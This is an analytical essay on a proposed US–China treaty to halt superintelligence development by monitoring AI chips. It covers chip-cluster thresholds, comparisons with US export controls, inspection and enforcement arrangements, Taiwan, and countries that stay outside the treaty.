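Technical improvements will not settle how much access is enough. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, not a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections. Chip negotiators could reach a similar result, in which states declare their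 fabs and report their output but deny inspectors the yield records that would show whether the reports were true.

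## What counts as a covered chip

Before inspectors can count chips, the parties have to agree which chips to count. They could draw the line by process node, by speed, by memory, by the purpose the designer had in mind, or by how many chips one owner has put together. Most of the proposals rely on purpose and give no number for the chip itself:

| Proposal | Chips covered | Number given |
|---|---|---|
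| Shavit, 2023 | Data-centre AI chips, not consumer graphics cards | None |
| Miotti treaty, 2023 | "Powerful" chips that could build a system above 10^21 FLOP | None for the chip |
| Secure Chips Agreement, 2024 | The most advanced AI chips, in large quantities | None |
| Aguirre, 2025 | AI hardware generally, with permits for large clusters | 10^18 FLOP/s for a cluster |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Three layers, by node, purpose and cluster size | 28 nanometres; 16 H100-equivalents |
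| Hardwired pause, 2026 | Chips that can train models | None |

Drafters can leave the number to later negotiations, but an inspector in a fab has to decide about every wafer.

### The MIRI draft's three layers

The widest layer is "advanced computer chips", which means any chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. Manufacturers have sold such chips since about 2011, and cars and routers commonly contain them. Scher and colleagues use this layer mainly to control trade with countries outside the agreement. They don't explain why they chose 28 nanometres, but Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, was made with that process. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 736, about a twentieth of an H100's.

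A threshold based only on process node would cover far too many chips. Many phones sold since 2023 contain three-nanometre processors, which are made on a more advanced process than the H100.

The middle layer is AI chips, defined as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations". It may also include hardware made for another purpose that can be effectively repurposed for AI. This broadens the definition considerably, because gaming graphics cards fit that description well. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the current AI boom, on two of them. Scher and colleagues leave a more precise definition to an annex.

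The innermost layer is the covered chip cluster, a set of AI chips with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s. To measure speed, the draft uses the same formula as US export rules:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 is there because each step contains two operations. The formula ignores speed gains from skipping zeros. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 on the assumption that it can skip half the numbers, whereas the draft counts 989 trillion. If negotiators used the advertised figure for some chips and the lower one for others, the limit would differ by a factor of two. With the lower figure, one H100 has a TPP of 15,824, and 16 of them have:

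16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP

Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same job. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly at the limit of 16 H100s and are not covered, but adding a third would bring all 24 chips under the rule. Chips in the same place count even if they are not connected, so a pallet of 17 boxed H100s would be covered.

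The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues added it to prevent people from secretly training one model across many small sites. Sites with slow connections usually each need to hold a complete copy of the model. If training takes about 12 bytes per weight, 1,280 gigabytes is enough for roughly 107 billion weights, fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

### What a fab inspector would need to know

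Scher and colleagues claim in their notes on production that AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips. This seems to conflict with their notes on definitions, where they write that "there isn't a bright line" between the two.

Anyone with access to the designs can easily tell a specialized AI chip from a phone processor. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, connections for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and large blocks of circuits for multiplying matrices. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor from 2023, has 19 billion transistors and no HBM. There is no bright line for the chips in between, including graphics cards and the processors in powerful laptops. Scher and colleagues also say that the easy distinction applies to current chips and could change.

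The notes on definitions avoid the problem by applying the limit to clusters. If chips can train or run AI models and together exceed the limit, their owner has to accept monitoring, whatever the chips were made for. This is a sensible rule for a data centre, but it does not help at a fab, where the dies do not yet belong to any cluster. Article VI requires inspectors to track every new AI chip from fabrication onwards, so they need a rule for which individual chips count as AI chips, and the definitions do not provide one.

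In most cases, inspectors could tell whether a chip is covered from the shape and arrangement of the circuits on its die. They could check the design for the circuits that connect to high-bandwidth memory, but not for the memory itself, which is joined to the processor only at packaging.

Some dies would still be ambiguous. Nvidia uses the same large die, the AD102, in the RTX 4090 gaming card and the L40S data-centre card. Neither card has HBM. The wafers look the same at the fab, and even TSMC may not know which product a die will go into. Inspectors would have to follow these dies to the plants that build the cards, or treat them all as AI chips and track a lot of gaming hardware as well.

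US export controls address a similar problem. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to help fabs and packaging companies comply. Under these rules, these companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless they can show otherwise.

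In the January 2025 version, one way to show that a chip was not covered was to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A fab can estimate that number from the area of the die and the density of its process, without judging what the chip is for. The test would exempt an A17 Pro but not an H100. It would also cover Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor with 92 billion transistors, so it needs exceptions.

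The main exception depends on who designed the chip, because BIS trusts some designers more than others. A rule that took effect in November 2026 leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers headquartered outside certain countries, including those in Israel, can no longer qualify as "authorized".

The United States and China could adopt the presumption and the transistor count, but not this exception, since neither would accept the word of the other's chip designers. A fab would then have to prove that a large die was not an AI chip, which would give it a reason to open its design records to inspectors.

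### Chips designed just below a limit

US export controls also provide the best record of how chip companies respond to a numerical limit. The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell China any chip with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which kept the TPP of the originals but cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s.

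BIS revised the limits a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the test for links, so a slower connection no longer exempted a fast chip. The strictest category now starts at a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), or at 1,600 for chips that also pack a lot of performance into a small area. BIS measures this as performance density:

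performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

A second category covered slower chips. It included moderately dense chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, and denser chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below the 2,400 and 3.2 limits, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9 on a die of 814 square millimetres. Nvidia also made a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of 4,707.

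The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80. Running trained models depends heavily on memory, so TPP understated the chip's usefulness. In April 2025 the US government required an export licence for the H20 because of its memory and link speeds, then allowed sales again that summer.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Compute Law Blog. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

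The MIRI draft handles such chips better than a limit on each chip would, because it adds up everything the owner has:

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 107 | 14 |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 24 | 54 | 54 |

An owner gains little by making each chip slower. The H20 shows why the memory test is also useful. If only speed were tested, someone could keep 106 H20s, with over 10,000 gigabytes of memory in total, outside monitored sites. The memory test reduces the limit to 13.

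Owners could still keep each cluster below the limit by spreading chips over many sites, and inspectors might not notice that the sites belonged together. The memory test also depends on how the annex defines memory. Some desktop computers share up to 512 gigabytes of memory between the main processor and the graphics processor, so if shared memory counts, three of them in one room might exceed the limit despite being slow.

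### The US threshold for foreign data centres

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets a limit on computing capacity in units that allow a direct comparison with the MIRI draft. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP:

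12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 / 253,184 ≈ 47 times the MIRI limit

TechCrunch's estimate of about 750 H100s, which UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* relayed, is close to this.

BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026 and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence.

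The MIRI draft's limit counts the chips in a cluster, whoever uses them, while the US threshold counts the capacity that a data centre provides to certain foreign companies. A site with 100,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese customer without a licence under this provision. It isn't entirely clear whether the US rule combines the capacity rented by several customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s at one site without a licence under this provision.

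BIS anticipated that operators would divide capacity among several buildings, so the limit applies across "linked data centers", which share workloads and data as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Like the H20, such a layout would be a lawful response to the wording of a limit. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, so it depends on purpose as well as size.

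The table adds Aguirre's threshold for cluster permits and two limits from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded. One was an exemption for small orders, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives as 26.9 million TPP. The other was a default allocation for many countries, which Mayer Brown (2025) gives as 790 million. The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed, as Scher and colleagues do:

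| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI covered cluster | 253,184 | 16 | 2 years |
| US data-centre rule, 2026 | 12,000,000 | 758 | 15 days |
| Aguirre's cluster permit | about 16,000,000 | about 1,000 | 12 days |
| Diffusion Rule, small orders | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 7 days |
| Diffusion Rule, one country | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 | 6 hours |

A Chinese company that rented just under 758 H100s abroad could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, in about 46 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take it more than four years. The US threshold therefore hinders work at the frontier but would allow training that the MIRI draft prohibits everywhere. BIS did not intend to prevent such training in general, and this provision does not limit companies from most other countries.

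### Why 16, and for how long

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents by working backwards from their limits on training. An owner of 16 unmonitored H100s would need only about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a developer needs approval, but two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training becomes illegal.

The draft also prevents developers from lowering their total by changing the number format. It counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers counts as 10^24, although its 16-bit equivalent is half that. The same number of 32-bit operations counts as 2 × 10^24.

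A smaller limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Article V gives states 120 days to declare every covered cluster, but the drafters' timetable allows two years to find those with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. They suggest the technical body might later reduce the limit to eight H100-equivalents.

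Better training methods would make any of these numbers obsolete. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, matching a run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would, after t years, take only:

10^24 / 3^t

| Years of progress | FLOP needed | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster that would still take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 H100s |
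| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 0.2 of an H100 |

Reducing the limit from 16 to eight would offset less than eight months of such progress. After about 3.6 years, the limit would have to cover a single RTX 4090 D to still give two years' protection. A little over four years from now, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that the draft prohibits today.

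Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind nearly all current chatbots, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and a treaty body might get little warning of the next such improvement.

Some of the erosion has probably happened already. The draft appeared in November 2025 with a training limit slightly below what strong models used at the time. If methods have improved at the average rate since then, a run of 10^24 FLOP can now train a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 a year ago, the size of DeepSeek-V3's run. To keep the original margin, negotiators would have to start from a limit of about 3 × 10^23.

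For this reason the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which is its most controversial provision. The draft argues that without this restriction, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable. The argument is sound if progress continues at anything like the current rate. It also implies that a treaty that only counted chips would be useful for a limited time. But a ban on research is much harder to enforce than inspecting a fab, because a few researchers with a good idea don't need a special plant.

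Cheaper hardware would give governments a reason to raise the limit, just as better training methods would give them a reason to lower it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule affects very few private individuals. If the price of computing speed fell by 30% a year, the same capacity would cost about $84,000 five years later. Small companies and some hobbyists would then exceed the limit unless governments raised it. The draft would slow the fall in prices by restricting the design of faster chips, and possibly research into consumer hardware that trains models efficiently.

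US export limits can move upwards as technology advances, because they are meant to keep China behind the United States. The strictest category in 2023 began at a TPP of 4,800, and since January 2026 officials have considered some sales to China of chips more than three times as fast. A limit meant to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's reach has to move downwards, which repeatedly brings new owners under the rules.

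Under the draft, the technical body would test models trained below the legal limit to see whether they were becoming too capable. Its director-general could then immediately lower the training limits or the cluster size if waiting posed a security risk. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so either the United States or China could restore the old limit by withholding its consent.

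## Who would enforce the rules, and how

The director-general's power to change a threshold for 30 days is an exception in the MIRI draft, where most decisions depend on the consent of both the United States and China. Inspectors may discover that chips are missing, but somebody still has to decide whether a state is responsible and what to do about it. The proposals give that job to very different bodies:

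| Proposal | Main body | Who orders inspections of suspected sites | Who finds a violation | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty, 2023 | Agency still to be negotiated | Left to a later protocol | Not specified | Report to the UN Security Council |
| Secure Chips Agreement, 2024 | International AI Agency, probably without China | Not specified | The agency | Loss of access to advanced chips |
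| Book website text, 2025 | Agency with a 15-member council | Majority of the council | Majority of the council | Sanctions, surrender of hardware, force |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Council of the United States and China | Both council members | Both council members | Sanctions, surrender of hardware, force |

The Miotti treaty leaves more about enforcement undecided than the other drafts do. Members would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so the council could act against a small country but not against either of them.

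Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that an international agency certify each state's rules for advanced AI, and that members not sell advanced chips to states without certification. This penalty could hurt an importer such as Saudi Arabia, but nobody could use it to withhold American chips from the United States. Aguirre's plan also favours the United States, because the company that sold a chip, which is usually American, is by default the one that can refuse to renew its licence.

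### A council of two

Article III of the MIRI draft gives the main decisions to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the director-general, who runs the technical body for a four-year term that the Council can renew once. The Council acts by consensus, so a proposal fails if one member objects. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, the consensus rule also covers dismissals, so one government could keep a director-general in office after the other had lost trust in them.

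Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement would work without both powers, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They leave room for more members and expect negotiations to settle who joins, but each new member would bring another veto. The Council could also invite non-member states to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but they would have no vote.

The earlier website text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads authority much more widely. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with an annual conference where every member state has one vote.

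| | Website text, September 2025 | Paper, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | United States and China at first |
| Appointing the director-general | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus |
| Amending the agreement | Any member state can block a change | Consensus of the Council |
| Paying for the regular budget | All members, on a scale based on UN contributions | Council members |
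| Data on declared training runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a violation | Shared with the United States and China |

Under the website text, eight of the 15 council members could order an inspection of an American or Chinese fab over that government's objection. Under the paper's version, the United States and China could impose amendments on South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies are essential to any scheme for monitoring chip production. Those three countries would pay nothing towards the regular budget, which may partly compensate them. The United States and China would also have much less reason to fear a ruling against them under the paper's version.

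### What the director-general can change alone

The director-general's emergency powers cover the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the production rules in Article VI.

If inspectors learned that a memory maker was sending stacks to an unmonitored assembly firm, the director-general could lower the legal limit on cluster size the same day. But changing the monitoring rules for such firms would require the ordinary procedure, in which either council member could veto the change.

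This omission is easy to defend for fabs, since a new fab takes years to build while a new training method can spread in weeks, but harder for packaging and server assembly, which companies can move more quickly. The technical body could still rely on Article VI's halt on unmonitored production, but the draft does not specify whether the body can withdraw a plant's approval.

### A shortfall at a fab

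In a hypothetical case, a fab in a member state other than the United States or China declares 50,000 working AI dies for March. Packaging plants receive 47,000, and inspectors count another 1,000 in the fab's stockroom, so 2,000 are missing. If somebody made the missing dies into H100s and ran them at half their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

Inspectors discover the gap on 1 April. The technical body must pass all its information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The same day, either country or another member notifies the fab's government, the Council and the director-general under Article XI. The government has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain the gap.

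The 2,000 missing dies may have an innocent explanation. If the fab printed about 66,700 dies and assumed a yield of 75%, but the true yield was 72%, the missing dies were all scrap. Inspectors could check this by counting and testing the scrap. Alternatively, a manager may have sold the dies privately. The government could then prosecute the manager and help recover the dies, which might end the dispute.

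If the explanation does not resolve the complaint, the member that complained can take the case to the Council on 6 April. The Council can ask the technical body for more documents and hold closed technical sessions. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's decision.

The member can also request a challenge inspection. Inspectors already work at the fab, so it would be more useful to search another site, such as a warehouse or an undeclared packaging plant. The missing dies alone do not show where to look, so members would need satellite images, other intelligence or a whistleblower. Article X would protect a technician who reported concealed chips against dismissal and prosecution, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented the report and offer the technician's family asylum. Scher and colleagues added these protections because they found none in the nuclear safeguards system.

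If a technician identifies a suspect warehouse and the Council immediately approves an inspection, the government must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from a member state can watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave, because a car could carry all the missing chip dies. The government under suspicion and the member that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors. No member has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, counting data centres, laboratories and chip plants together.

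On 9 April the inspectors find the dies. The Council then decides, again by consensus, whether the state broke the agreement. It can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take "protective actions", which can include force.

In this favourable case, inspectors enter the warehouse eight days after discovering the gap. By then, a die stolen on 1 March would have been missing for 39 days. The thieves could have completed a 12-day training run if they had packaged the dies and installed the chips within 27 days, which would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. Weekly accounts would save more time than giving the government a shorter deadline to explain.

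### Could a council member block an inspection of itself?

A council member could block an investigation of itself. Article X requires consensus for a challenge inspection, and neither it nor Article III makes an exception when a council member is the suspect. If a suspected fab were in China, Beijing could block the inspection, veto the technical body's decisions about the fab and prevent the Council from finding a violation. Washington could do the same for a fab in Arizona, and each could also protect its allies.

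Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

Negotiators could not copy that rule exactly, because a council of two would have nobody left to vote when one member accused the other. If they excluded only the accused, the United States could order inspections in China alone, and China could do the same in the United States, though the limit of 20 a year would restrict how often this happened. Two rivals might well prefer a fixed number of inspections that neither has to request, although each could still delay them by objecting to the inspectors.

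The veto does less damage if challenge inspections are only a backup. Both powers would take part in routine monitoring, receive all the technical body's data and run their own intelligence programmes. Members also promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide prohibited activity from them. Shavit would treat a blocked inspection as a sign of guilt. But if no international body can rule on the evidence, the other power has to decide alone what to do.

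### Protective actions

Article XII allows any member to act against a state or group, inside or outside the agreement, on "credible evidence" that it is developing or about to develop superintelligence in breach of the rules. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chip clusters, destroy AI hardware by military means or disable the facilities involved.

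The article also bars members from using an action to take territory or resources or to change a government, and requires them to reduce harm to civilians "wherever practical". The acting state has to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements or treat it as aggression. The Council reviews each action afterwards.

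Members need no advance permission to act, even to bomb a warehouse, although sending inspectors there requires the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but a council member can prevent any ruling against itself. In the later review, the Council likewise could not condemn an American strike unless the United States agreed. The website text also lets members act without permission, but a majority of its 15-member council could condemn the action afterwards.

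The missing dies would probably not justify force on their own. Under Article II, a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be pursuing superintelligence, but breaching the production rules creates no such presumption. An accuser would need evidence of what the dies were for, such as a secret cluster already running. Negotiators should state this explicitly, because otherwise a three-percentage-point error in a yield estimate could become a reason for an attack.

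The legal basis for enforcement is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that threats from superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and states have long disagreed about how far the right extends beyond that. Members could agree not to object to pre-emptive action against one another, but a country outside the agreement would not have agreed to this.

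Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. Iran faced UN sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed many of its centrifuges, and Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither target had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which acquired them, has faced sanctions but no comparable strikes. These cases show that powerful states sometimes attack weaker ones, but they are weak evidence of what the United States would do if it suspected China of hiding a cluster.

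The drafters argue that stating the threat openly strengthens deterrence and lets the agreement limit force that states might use anyway. This argument is good when the suspected state is much weaker than its accusers. Between nuclear powers, however, a strike could lead to a war as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent. The drafters accept this danger because they consider one superintelligence comparable to a mass nuclear exchange. A government that thought the risk from AI was much smaller would have little reason to sign Article XII.

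### Taiwan's place in the agreement

Taiwan makes most of the processors that the agreement would track, but it probably could not join as a state. Scher and colleagues therefore propose copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which the IAEA carries out under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan would accept both routine and challenge inspections without being a member.

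The nuclear model is encouraging because China, a member of the IAEA, has tolerated it for decades. However, the IAEA answers to a board of many governments, while the technical body in the MIRI draft would answer to only two, including China, which claims Taiwan. Taiwan would take on a member's duties but could not open a dispute or request a challenge inspection, since only members can do so.

The wording of Article X would also cause trouble. It requires the "nation in which the site is present" to grant access and the inspected party to approve the inspectors. Beijing would argue that China is that nation for a TSMC fab in Taiwan.

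Article XII is even more dangerous. China could claim to have evidence that a TSMC fab was diverting chips to a secret project and present an attack on the fab as a protective action. The ban on annexation might not restrain Beijing, which already regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. The United States could call the attack unjustified, but the Council could not do so without China's vote.

A separate agreement with Taiwan could reduce these risks. It would need to put Taiwan's own authorities in charge of admitting and approving inspectors, let them raise disputes, and forbid protective actions on the island without the consent of both council members. China might resist terms that made Taiwan look like a state, so the text would have to avoid describing it as one.

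Belfield avoids most of this problem by leaving China out.

### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Enforcement against non-members is therefore central to the draft. Article I would deny non-members AI chips and plants that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It would also require members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop dangerous projects in non-member countries.

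The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that such a coalition could succeed without every country joining. The United States, China and their close allies control nearly all the companies that can make advanced chips, so non-members could not replace their chips as they wore out. Members would also bar their citizens from funding, teaching or joining banned research abroad.

The team expects most countries to join for practical reasons. Members would be able to use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs paid. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on raw materials, and members might sabotage prohibited projects.

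The team also accepts that countries outside the agreement would cause problems even if they never came close to superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them, and might secretly move research there. Companies in those countries could undercut competitors that bore the cost of inspections, which would give firms elsewhere a reason to lobby against joining.

The argument depends heavily on China being a member, because China is the country best placed to replace the foreign suppliers. It also depends on how fast research advances outside the coalition. A non-member that owned 10,000 H100s and lost a fifth of the original stock each year would have 2,000 left after four years. If its training methods improved by about 50% a year, those 2,000 chips could do as much as the original 10,000 did at the start. At the threefold yearly improvement that the drafters assume for the world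 today, they could match 162,000 chips using the original methods.

The team replies that a country short of chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. This is plausible because researchers need chips to test their ideas, but nobody knows how quickly such a country would progress. Restricting skilled researchers may therefore matter as much as restricting hardware.

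The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than the team suggests. The team wants participation at least as wide as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Most governments would call a treaty with only four such cases a success, but the drafters say a single superintelligence would be a catastrophe.

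### Leaving with the fabs intact

A country could also join, build up its chip industry and then leave. During its 12 months' notice, Article XV would require it to move its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to another country, under control that the Council approves, or to make them permanently unusable. Under the draft's 28-nanometre definition, this equipment would include machines that make ordinary chips for cars and phones.

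A small importer of chips could comply with the conditions for withdrawal. The United States or China would have to destroy or give away a large part of an industry, and each would still have a vote on the Council that approved the arrangements. A government willing to give up that much would have little reason to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

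They suggest stronger, optional measures. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several governments. States could also place their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew from the agreement.

These measures would work better for chips than for fabs. A state that had left the agreement could make new chips without the locks and install them at home.
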